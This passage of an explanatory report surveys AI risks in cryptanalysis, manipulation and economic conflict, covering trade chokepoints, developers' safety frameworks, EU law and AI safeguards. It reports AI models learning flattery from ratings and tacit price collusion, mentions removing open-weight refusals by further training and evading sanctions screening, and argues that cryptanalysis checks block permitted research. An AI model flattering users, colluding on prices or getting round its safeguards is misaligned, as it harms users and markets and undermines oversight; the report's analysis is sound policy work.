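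Firms can make the same mistake together without AI. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo examined a week when several hedge funds with similar computerised strategies lost heavily. They thought one fund had probably sold quickly, which lowered the value of the other funds' holdings and forced them to sell too.

It is much less clear that AI has already made such episodes more likely. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of AI uses at British financial firms involved fully autonomous decisions. AI agents have improved a lot since, so the figure may be out of date. Human approval also helps less if every approver sees the same recommendation and has only seconds to act. Someone who knew how a widely used model reacted to news could try to make it sell by spreading a false report, though there is no well-documented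 case of this.

### Trade dependence as a weapon

A state that wants to harm another country's economy can usually do more damage by cutting off something that country needs than by spreading rumours. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how ordinary trade creates this power. If one country can stop trading more easily than its partner can, it can demand concessions just by threatening to stop. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's, so a break would have done far more harm to Bulgaria.

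Hirschman also devised a measure of how concentrated a country's trade is. The version in common use, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, squares each supplier's share and adds the results. For suppliers with 80%, 10% and 10% of a market, it is

0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66

Four equal suppliers give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. A single supplier gives 1, the maximum.

The index matters because other suppliers can usually raise their deliveries only so far. Suppose a country needs 100 tonnes of a metal, its largest supplier stops selling, and each of the others can deliver half as much again. In the concentrated market, the largest supplier provided 80 tonnes and the two small ones can raise their combined deliveries from 20 tonnes to 30, so 70% of the need goes unmet. If there were four equal suppliers instead, the remaining three could deliver 112.5 tonnes, which is more than the country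 needs.

A government that wants to protect itself would rank its imports by this index and start at the top. It might move 30% of its purchases from the dominant supplier to the two small ones, making the shares 50%, 25% and 25% and lowering the index to 0.375. A hostile government could use the same ranking and start with the goods for which it is the dominant supplier. In 2021 the European Commission used the index, with other tests, to identify 137 products in sensitive industries for which the EU depended heavily on foreign suppliers. The list helps Europe decide what to stockpile, but also helps anyone deciding which supplies to withhold from it. About half of the imports of these products, by value, came from China.

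The index can also mislead because it ignores stockpiles, substitutes and shared sources further up the supply chain. If four equal-sized suppliers all buy from the same refinery, the final product has an index of 0.25, but the refining stage has an index of 1. Rare-earth magnets show how much such a stage can matter. China refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, and after it restricted exports of seven of them in April 2025, some foreign carmakers had to pause production within weeks. There is no public evidence that AI helped to choose rare earths as a target, and experts had been discussing them as one for years.

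### Networks with chokepoints

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) extends Hirschman's argument from trade between pairs of countries to global networks. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. States with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

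Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries banks' instructions for international payments. The United States obtained SWIFT data after the attacks of September 2001 to trace terrorist funding. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Because SWIFT is a hub, this cut most of the links between those banks and thousands of others at once, where cutting each link separately would have been slow.

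Using an economic chokepoint can weaken it by encouraging other countries to build alternatives. Russia and China have built their own payment systems, partly to reduce their exposure to Western sanctions. But a new network is of little use until many others join, so the original hub can keep its power for a long time.

### What AI has done so far

The clearest public evidence of AI in economic conflict concerns sanctions evasion. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, earning money for the regime in defiance of sanctions. Some could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without the model. This looks like real uplift, because North Korea previously had to train such workers for years. The extra income from using AI is unknown. A UN panel estimated in 2024 that North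 Korea's overseas IT workers earned between $250 million and $600 million a year, but that covers the whole scheme, which began long before the workers had capable models.

AI can help enforce sanctions. Banks compare customers' names with official lists, and differences in spelling cause false alarms and missed matches. Jeffrey Allen and Max Hatfield of the Federal Reserve found in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (2025) that language models produced 92% fewer false alarms than the best conventional matching program and detected 11% more true matches. The models were more than 10,000 times slower, so a bank might use them only to check doubtful cases. An evader could run the same kind of model to find a spelling or address that a bank would probably miss.

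No AI system is publicly known to have planned an economic attack on a state. This is weak evidence that none has, since governments keep such plans secret. AI might add little to the simplest attacks, because an official can calculate a concentration index in a spreadsheet, and the power to withhold a metal or close a payment network comes from controlling it. AI might help more with finding hidden dependencies, for example by combining customs records and company reports to discover that four competing suppliers all rely on one refinery. Companies want the same information so they can find a second refinery before they need it.

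## What company rules, laws and safeguards cover

AI developers publish *safety frameworks*, which list the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Each ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, is a threshold that triggers particular safeguards when a model reaches it. Developers also have usage policies, which tell customers what they may do. The thresholds are better evidence than the policies of what developers fear most, because they largely determine what a company tests for before release.

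### What the safety frameworks include

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, which it says covers hacking and harmful manipulation, among other risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) sets misuse levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and harmful manipulation.

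OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, adds harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Chinese companies have published less. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight developers and names frameworks for the five Western ones, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The Chinese example in the table comes from a state-backed research institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory's researchers reported that most of the models they tested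 had passed the yellow line for persuasion.

| Developer | Threshold for cryptanalysis? | For manipulation? | For economic harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None of its own | Listed as a risk, but without levels | No |
| Google DeepMind | None of its own | Yes, though exploratory | No |
| Anthropic | None of its own | Only in the compliance framework | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | None of its own | Yes | No |

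A new attack on a cipher might count as hacking. OpenAI's highest hacking tier describes a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A practical attack on RSA would probably qualify, but none of OpenAI's examples mentions ciphers, so an evaluator could work through all of them without testing whether a model can break one.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns fields in which fast progress could threaten international security. The findings behind the NSA's December warning suggest that cryptography is one of them. But Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, and for now the company tests only for AI research.

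The gap is widest for economic harm. OpenAI counts purely financial losses of more than $1 billion from a single incident as severe, but it has no category for causing them by rigging a market. The "single incident" condition also leaves out harm that builds up slowly. By Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates, coordinated rents cost American tenants more than $1 billion a year, but the loss came month by month.

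A threshold is also less binding than it sounds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026 the company has separated its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability.

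### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added manipulation

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion. It would have rated a model "high" if the model's content was as persuasive as a person who can change opinion across a whole country, such as a political campaign manager. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

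According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the new framework tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that persuasion is measurable. It fits the last criterion less well, because most of the effect on political opinions fades within months. That reasoning is weaker for fraud, because a victim who changes their mind a month later has still lost the money.

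Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. A representative quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) said the company had developed a new set of tests for this ability. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level exploratory, and said that as AI becomes part of everyday life, people need to know that nobody can misuse it to manipulate them harmfully.

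The two companies now disagree mainly about when to look for manipulation. In its governance framework of May 2026, OpenAI again lists manipulation as a risk, but says that monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with it than testing beforehand. OpenAI (2026) adds that the Preparedness Framework, which leaves out persuasion, remains the foundation of its approach.

OpenAI has a good argument for using monitoring against propaganda. A campaign's success depends on its audience, its fake accounts and which newspapers will print its articles, and a test before release can't reproduce these. But monitoring can be slow. The Iranian operators who used ChatGPT placed articles for more than a year before OpenAI banned them. Monitoring is also unsuitable for a fault that reaches every user at once. A test for flattery, for example, would have taken OpenAI very little effort compared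 with withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Manipulation under European law

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main ban applies if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and either that is their aim or they have that effect.
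3. People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a harmful way.

The fourth condition, significant harm, excludes many cases. A companion app that delays someone's goodbye by a minute or two has probably not caused significant harm, though the same pleas every night for a year might. If the studio behind the fraudulent dating apps had European users, the ban would apply to it more clearly, because its deception cost customers money. The word "effect" means that a company can break the law without intending to manipulate anyone. The European Commission noted in its February 2025 guidelines that a system can learn to manipulate people because doing so earns higher human ratings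 in training, which is close to what happened with GPT-4o. The ban doesn't cover a model that persuades people with large numbers of accurate facts, even though this was among the most effective approaches in the experiments.

Developers of the most powerful models can also sign the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to assess four risks, namely harmful manipulation, CBRN weapons, hacking and loss of control. The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI's definition concentrates on influence operations and elections, so it might not cover a model that is unusually good at talking individuals out of their savings. Signatories also have to look for other risks, which could include cryptanalysis and economic harm, but each company mostly decides for itself whether to include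 those two. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of obeying the law.

### Market rules when nobody agreed or intended anything

Competition law covers agreements between firms. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty forbids agreements and "concerted practices". Firms that agree to use the same pricing program break these laws just as they would by agreeing on the prices themselves. The US Justice Department brought such a case in 2015 against a seller of posters on Amazon. Competitors can also reach an agreement through a shared supplier, such as RealPage.

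If two petrol stations' pricing programs separately learn that undercutting each other is unprofitable, there may be no agreement between the owners to find. The European Commission's guidelines hold a firm responsible for its pricing program much as it would be for an employee, but this doesn't help if the program only does what a person could lawfully do, such as watching competitors' prices and responding to them. Legislators can address part of the problem by regulating the software instead of looking for an agreement. In 2025, New York banned landlords from knowingly or recklessly following rent recommendations from software that pools several owners' data. A similar rule for programs that learn from public prices would be much harder to write, because shopkeepers also look at public prices when setting their own.

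Market manipulation law varies more by country. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, regulators can act against orders that give a false signal about supply or demand without proving intent to mislead. The American ban on "spoofing", which is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, requires proof of intent. Michael Coscia, a trader, became the first person criminally convicted under that ban in 2015, after the programmer who wrote his software testified that the large orders were meant as decoys. If a program learned to spoof without being programmed to, prosecutors would have no such witness, so regulators could act more easily under European law.

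International law does little to restrain economic warfare. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had not broken the customary rule against intervention by cutting aid to Nicaragua and imposing a trade embargo on it. A government that used AI to choose which metal to withhold from another country would probably break trade agreements at most.

### Export controls on code-breaking

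Cryptanalysis is the only activity in these three fields that export law names directly. The US export control list restricts products and software designed for "cryptanalytic functions", which defeat a cipher to obtain keys, passwords or readable text. Someone who wrote a program to break a bank's encryption could therefore need a licence to sell it abroad.

Export controls have two large gaps. They generally don't apply to published research, so anyone may post a paper describing an attack on a cipher. They also depend on what a product is designed to do, and general-purpose models aren't designed specifically to break ciphers. A foreign customer can therefore get the expertise for an attack from such a model without importing a controlled product.

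### Anthropic's ban on new attacks

Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cryptanalysis, so the company acted through its usage policy. On 8 December 2026 it banned customers from using Claude to develop new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography, including by solving the mathematical problems its security depends on. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announced the rule and the automatic checks that enforce it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was improving quickly at mathematics and cryptography and that safeguards had to keep pace, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption*.

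Customers may still add encryption to an app or look for bugs in encryption software. *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects the checks to affect fewer than 60 in every million sessions (0.006%) with its Opus model. The company also warned that the checks may block some permitted work, such as designing new ciphers or researching number theory.

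The 0.006% figure is a poor measure of how much the checks hinder research. Most people never ask about lattices, so a check could block every cryptographer who uses Claude and still affect a tiny share of sessions. The share of honest cryptography sessions that the checks interrupt would be a more useful figure. The checks also protect the schemes meant to replace today's ciphers, so an outside researcher who wanted to test a future scheme like HAWK before NIST adopted it might find Claude's help blocked. In that case, the rule would delay the kind of discovery that did the most good in 2026.

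### Filtering what a model learns

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill by removing the relevant material from its training data. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share of tasks it failed. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so general improvement added much more hacking skill than filtering removed, probably because hacking is mostly ordinary programming.

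Filtering would probably work even less well in mathematics. The number field sieve builds on school algebra and number theory, and a model trained without them would be bad at mathematics. A developer could remove papers on cryptanalysis, but Anthropic's results suggest that a strong model can find new attacks from general mathematics and a description of the cipher.

In psychology, it isn't clear what training data to remove. Models persuade mainly with information, not psychological techniques, so removing psychology textbooks would leave them with most of their persuasive power and make them worse at helping therapists. The pricing experiments are also discouraging, because language models reached high prices after being asked only to maximise long-run profit.

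### Refusals, monitoring and vetted access

Refusals work best when a request reveals its purpose. Anthropic can automate its check for requests like "find a faster attack on P-256" because their purpose is clear, unlike that of "write a friendly reply to this message" or "set next week's price". To stop the fraudulent dating apps by refusing, Claude would also have had to turn away many honest role-playing services.

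Account monitoring works better against manipulation, because a campaign needs many messages and leaves a pattern across accounts. A propagandist who loses an account also has to stop or start again. In October 2026, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* gathered the company's scattered rules on fake accounts and invented news sites into one section, which applies to both commercial and political deception and also covers building tools for such campaigns. Monitoring is much less useful against a mathematical discovery, because a cryptanalyst who loses an account after finding an attack still knows the attack.

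Vetted access means giving a risky ability only to people whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Anthropic lets security professionals apply for help with work that it would otherwise block, such as searching for vulnerabilities. Before general release, it gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws first. But vetted users are still banned from using its models to develop new cryptographic attacks. The ban is defensible for ciphers already in use, since one leaked attack would harm everyone who relies on them, but it is harder to justify for ciphers that nobody uses yet.

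None of these safeguards is well suited to economic misuse. The AI company sees a request for a price or a trade, but the evidence of manipulation is in the market. Exchanges and regulators can see many firms' orders together, so they are better able to notice, for example, that prices stopped falling after two competitors installed new software.

### How long a delay lasts

A company can also hold back a model until defenders have prepared. How much this helps depends on how soon somebody else releases a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gives a longer gap.

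A delay of three to seven months is long enough to repair many software flaws, but replacing a cipher takes years. The delay may be longer for the unpublished encryption findings, because they came from unreleased models and these estimates compare public ones. The estimates are also based on average benchmark scores, so they don't show when an open-weight model will become good at cryptanalysis.

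Once such a model is available, no company can monitor users' accounts or check who they are, and users can remove the model's refusals with a little more training. Filtering the training data is the only one of these safeguards that stays in the model after release, which makes it attractive to a company like Moonshot despite its modest effect. A determined user can still train the model on the missing material, which for mathematics is in any university library.

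### The case against adding categories

Every new category takes money and skilled people away from the existing ones. A company that releases several models a year would have to keep repeating at least part of a study as large as Google DeepMind's on manipulation. Anthropic's spending on its searches for new attacks is small for a leading developer, though large for a university or a start-up. The shortage of people who can judge results such as the AES attack is probably a more serious constraint than money.

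Vague thresholds are a bigger problem. Under OpenAI's old "high" level for persuasion, nobody can say how many percentage points of changed opinion make a model equal to a national campaign manager. Models now beat debating champions in text conversations, but people could reasonably disagree about whether they have reached that level. Thresholds are hard to define even for developers' highest priorities. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in both April and July 2026, and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". A threshold for economic harm would be even harder to define, because the same pricing program may be harmless in a market with five sellers and harmful in one with two.

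This objection is weakest for cryptanalysis, where attacks are already measured by the number of operations they need. A company could, for example, set the threshold at finding an attack that needs fewer than 2⁸⁰ operations against any cipher in a current standard. But a model can reach that threshold only by producing the attack, so the company would learn of the danger only once the attack existed. Tests on weakened ciphers, like those in CryptanalysisBench, could give an earlier warning. A company could track how many rounds of AES its models can break, and tighten access as the number approaches the ten used in AES-128.

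## How domain experts take part in AI development

A company that wanted a threshold for cryptanalysis would need a cryptographer to tell it which attacks matter. It would need a psychologist for manipulation and an economist for price-fixing. Domain experts can help imagine harms, build tests, check results and decide whom to tell about a dangerous finding, and they can advise on how to release a product. AI companies have used outside experts at most of these stages, but have nearly always made the decisions themselves.

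### Imagining harms

In September 2023 OpenAI invited specialists to help it look for dangers in its models, a practice known as red-teaming. OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network* listed 26 fields of interest, including psychology, persuasion, economics and finance. It did not list mathematics or cryptography, and the closest entry was steganography, the hiding of messages. The omission was understandable, since according to Anthropic language models could not break even the most basic ciphers as late as mid-2025. But it shows that choosing experts from a list of known worries can miss risks that emerge later.

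OpenAI selected the members, paid them for each project and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. Some would work only five to ten hours a year.

Applications closed in December 2023. A year later, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) introduced two papers, one on outside red-teamers and one on automated red-teaming, in which a model generates the attacks. Automation can produce thousands of variations on a known harm, but somebody has to think of the harm first. OpenAI has since published terms for outside assessors. Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, summarises them as including controlled access to early versions of models and agreements that let assessors publish without sensitive details. Its examples of expert testers come from biosafety, medicine and cybersecurity. If these are typical, the range of fields has narrowed since 2023.

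### Building tests

Someone who doesn't know a field can easily build a test that measures the wrong thing. The 2023 invitation pointed applicants to a sample test called MakeMePay, in which one model tries to talk another into donating money. A psychologist would want to know whether a model that agrees to donate resembles a person who agrees to.

Anthropic worked with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin on CryptanalysisBench, and they published the results jointly. The academics' expertise matters most in deciding what counts as breaking a cipher, since a model that exploits a mistake in the sample code hasn't found a flaw in the cipher itself. The academics depended on AI companies for access to models, and safeguards stopped them from scoring two of the newest ones.

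In 2024 the research group Epoch AI paid more than 60 mathematicians to write very hard problems for the FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI had funded the work and could see most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch's contract kept it from disclosing this until OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch apologised and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nothing suggests that OpenAI broke this promise, but the mathematicians should have been able to decide for themselves whether to rely on it.

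### Checking results

Anthropic's attack on seven-round AES shows how much work checking an AI's results can take. An AI model came up with the attack in about a week. Anthropic's researchers, who weren't cryptographers, then spent several hundred hours learning enough to validate it and write the paper. The company also consulted academics, and admitted that it was "reaching the limits of our own knowledge".

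If checking took 300 hours at $150 an hour, it would cost $45,000, a little under half of the $100,000 that the model's work cost. A tenfold drop in the price of running the model would cut the cost of finding the attack to $10,000, but checking it would still cost $45,000. An AES specialist would need far fewer hours, but there are few of them.

In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green calls verification the bottleneck. Models can produce real results, but in Green's experience they are much better at producing results that only look real. Computer-checked proofs help with attacks that nobody can run, such as the one on AES, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem matches the announced result. For example, a proof that a program eventually factors any number could be correct but useless, because trial division also does that.

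Experts can check a public claim quickly if they care enough. Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* describes how a possible quantum attack on a lattice-related problem alarmed cryptographers for about a week before the attack appeared to fail. Psychologists take longer because they have to recruit new participants. It took a study of almost 77,000 people to show that early estimates of how much personal data adds to persuasion were probably too high.

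### Deciding disclosure

HAWK's designers heard about the attack on their scheme in June 2026, about a month before Anthropic published it. Anthropic also gave advance copies to US government and industry partners, and arranged for a notice to go to NIST's public mailing list on the day of publication. The designers had time to study the attack, but Anthropic decided when to publish, which mattered little because nobody was using HAWK.

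Anthropic consulted a larger group about the November lattice results, which concerned standards already in use. The panel that assessed them, the CIRG, lists 21 cryptographers on its website and says they advise on how to disclose a break and communicate with those affected. Anthropic sent the results to only some members of the panel. According to CIRG's statement, "several of us" received them on 16 November, two weeks before publication.

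Steve Weis, the Anthropic researcher who had factored RSA-896, was the first to tell the public about the panel. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that he described it as independent and "not an Anthropic group". At that point, the panel's website did not explain how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority.

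Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026) gives more detail, but it is weak evidence because it is an AI-written summary of one person's account. Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, said that Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa of the Swiss university EPFL started the initiative to connect AI companies, NIST and academics. About 20 lattice specialists met at MIT, and Anthropic sent out roughly 26 results. Publication slipped from 25 November to 27 November and then to 30 November while rumours spread. Drake blamed accidental leaks, saying that too many people knew and used ordinary office chat software.

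A larger panel catches more mistakes but is also more likely to leak. If each member had a 2% chance of leaking, a panel of five would leak about 10% of the time and a panel of 20 about 33%. A leak did limited harm in the case of the lattice papers because the attack was too slow to be practical. A panel of five might be the better choice for a practical attack on elliptic curves.

The US government has been involved in the most sensitive decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI say they were in "close consultation on what to disclose and when" with US officials about their unpublished findings. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports this kind of coordination among AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. But Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research itself.

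### Advising on deployment

Psychologists and clinicians have influenced AI development most in how chatbots respond to people in distress. On 14 October 2025 OpenAI announced an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, mostly researchers in psychology, psychiatry and human–computer interaction. OpenAI said it would remain responsible for its decisions. It also draws on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. More than 170 of them helped with an update to ChatGPT that month by writing ideal answers and rating replies.

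Anthropic set up an Economic Advisory Council in April 2025. Its economists advise on the effects of AI on jobs and growth, and suggest research for the company's Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude at work. These subjects are important, but an economist could advise on them without ever being asked whether Claude would help two shops keep their prices high.

### Who sets the terms

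The table gives the terms on which the experts took part, as far as they are public.

| Stage and case | Who chose the experts | Who paid | What they saw | Could they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining harms: OpenAI's 2023 network | OpenAI | OpenAI | New and existing models | Restricted by non-disclosure agreements |
| Building tests: CryptanalysisBench | Anthropic and university partners | Not public | Models' attacks and scores | Yes, jointly with Anthropic |
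| Checking results: the AES attack | Anthropic, mostly its own staff | Anthropic | The attack and the model's reasoning | Yes, as company research |
| Deciding disclosure: HAWK | Nobody, since they had designed the scheme | No payment reported | The attack, a month early | They confirmed it the day after publication |
| Deciding disclosure: lattice papers | The panel's organisers | Not public; members serve in a personal capacity | The results, two weeks early | Yes, their own assessment |
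| Advising on deployment: OpenAI's council and clinicians | OpenAI | Not public | What OpenAI shows them | Not public |
| Advising on deployment: Anthropic's economists | Anthropic | Not public | Plans for economic research | Not public |

None of these groups is known to have had the power to stop a release. That power belongs mainly to company leaders. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Since 2024, a committee of OpenAI's board has also been able to hold back a model. Zico Kolter, its first chair after it gained that power, was a university professor, but his field was machine learning.

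The US government may have more power over AI development than it admits. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and that the NSA examines such models more closely than the public knows. VandeHei names no source for this. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that the agency disputes reports that it asked companies to pause code-breaking research. OpenAI's Sam Altman seems content to let officials decide such matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, quotes remarks in which Altman expected the government to set the "rules of engagement" for cryptography, including who sees what and when.

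### Whether expert advice changes anything

The best published measurement comes from OpenAI's work with clinicians, who compared replies from the updated GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations. They judged that the update reduced undesirable replies by 39% on serious mental health problems, 42% on emotional dependence and 52% on suicide and self-harm.

These figures don't isolate what the clinicians contributed, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. To measure their contribution, OpenAI would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the clinicians' guidance and one without, and have other clinicians rate the replies blind. Pairs of raters also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Even so, the reductions are large, and engineers alone probably would not have known how to reply well to a delusional user.

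In other areas, the evidence consists of individual cases. CIRG's estimate of the lattice attack's cost gave the public a figure to compare with the rumours. A panic still began in the bitcoin market days later, over a different finding that the panel had not publicly assessed.

A company that chooses and pays its advisers has an obvious conflict of interest, because it can stop consulting those whose advice is unwelcome. In cryptography, the people best able to judge an attack also often built the system under attack. CIRG's members include Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells a form of encryption whose practical versions rely on structured lattices, and another CIRG member is affiliated with the same company. *Fortune* partly disclosed Goldwasser's interest by naming the company and its product. Excluding everyone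 with a stake would leave hardly anyone who understands the subject. It is more practical to publish members' interests, include some members who would gain from a successful attack, and give enough detail for outsiders to check the group's conclusions. CIRG's statement provided only some of that detail, giving a formula for the attack's running time but not the assumptions behind its own cost estimate.

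Confidentiality is easier to justify in cryptography than in the other fields, because a leaked attack can't be taken back. A psychologist who finds that a companion app makes lonely people dependent has no such reason to keep quiet. A non-disclosure agreement could reflect this difference by covering the method of an attack until users have had time to switch, and leaving the expert free to reveal that a problem exists and that the company knows about it.

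Involving experts late is harder to excuse. On the day OpenAI announced its well-being council, Altman posted that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for verified adults. Several members had already advised OpenAI informally on parental controls, but the full council can't have reviewed a decision that Altman announced on its first day. Companies reply that they have to move quickly and that advisers can still influence how they carry out a decision. Advisers consulted at that stage can change the wording of a warning, but they have much less influence over whether the company offers the product.

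Lack of time limits experts' involvement most. If each member of OpenAI's network gave ten hours a year, the 300 hours assumed above for checking the AES attack would use all the time 30 members gave that year. Academics also have their own students and papers, and journals rarely reward them for confirming that a model was right. Paying universities to release a few specialists from teaching would probably help more than adding members to the network.

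The most important objection to experts taking part in AI development is that their data makes models more capable. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models for training its systems. Someone who can teach a model to value a company can also teach it which parts of the accounts are easiest to manipulate. In psychology, Hackenburg and colleagues collected conversations to study persuasion and also used them to train a scoring model, which made a small open-weight model much more persuasive.

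One argument for helping is that companies will train models on finance and persuasion whether or not safety experts take part, so if the experts refuse, the main loss is the tests. This is convincing for a test that produces a score, but less convincing for one that produces thousands of expertly graded examples of successful manipulation. A contract can ban training on test material, and an outside body can hold part of it back, as Epoch did with some of the FrontierMath problems, but neither measure helps once the researchers publish the data.

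### Professional ethics in the three fields

Professional norms can apply to experts who never work for an AI company. Of the three fields, psychology has the strongest norms. The American Psychological Association has had an ethics code since 1953. In the United States, an ethics board must normally approve federally funded research on people before it starts, whereas a mathematician needs no permission to look for a faster way to factor numbers.

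Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, has spent about a decade trying to persuade colleagues that their work raises ethical questions. He and the historian of mathematics Piers Bursill-Hall described levels of ethical engagement among mathematicians. At the lowest level, mathematicians believe their subject raises no ethical questions. At higher levels, they recognise the questions, then discuss them with colleagues, then take part in the decisions of companies and governments, and finally call out harmful work by others. In 2023 Chiodo and Dennis Müller published a manifesto that turns these ideas into questions for each stage of a project, from whether to begin it to how to respond if it goes wrong.

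Under the American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines, mathematicians whose work may affect public safety should disclose the implications to their employers and, if necessary, the public. Publicly disclosing an unpatched attack on a cipher could cause the harm the guideline is meant to prevent, so in such cases it is of little use without advice on whom to tell first. Cryptographers have developed their own customs for this. In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), Phillip Rogaway argued that they should also consider whom their research makes more powerful.

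Psychology's review system is also of limited use here. Under US regulations, ethics boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as a risk of the research. A board can protect the 900 people in a debate experiment, but it isn't supposed to consider whether the findings would help a scammer. The University of Zurich's covert test on Reddit went ahead after an ethics review. Professional bodies can also fail. An independent review in 2015 found that officials of the American Psychological Association had worked with the US Defense Department to keep the association's ethics guidance on interrogations loose.

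Economics has less to build on. The American Economic Association's code of conduct, adopted in 2018, stresses honesty and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. It would cover an economist who hid that a pricing company had paid them, but not one who openly taught the company's software to avoid price wars.

Psychology's system of approving research in advance would suit mathematics badly, because nobody knows beforehand what a search for attacks will find. A duty that begins when someone finds something dangerous is more workable. Chiodo's question about emergencies is therefore probably the most useful part of the manifesto for cryptographers, who could decide in advance whom to call and how long to wait before publishing.

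### Panels, government evaluators and funded access

Reformers have proposed three main ways to make expert review more regular. One is a standing panel, which would keep specialists ready before the next discovery. According to Basis Desk, Drake said that CIRG's organisers hope to create a successor, ideally an independent non-profit. A permanent panel could agree its rules on leaks, conflicts and payment in advance, but it would still see only what companies choose to send.

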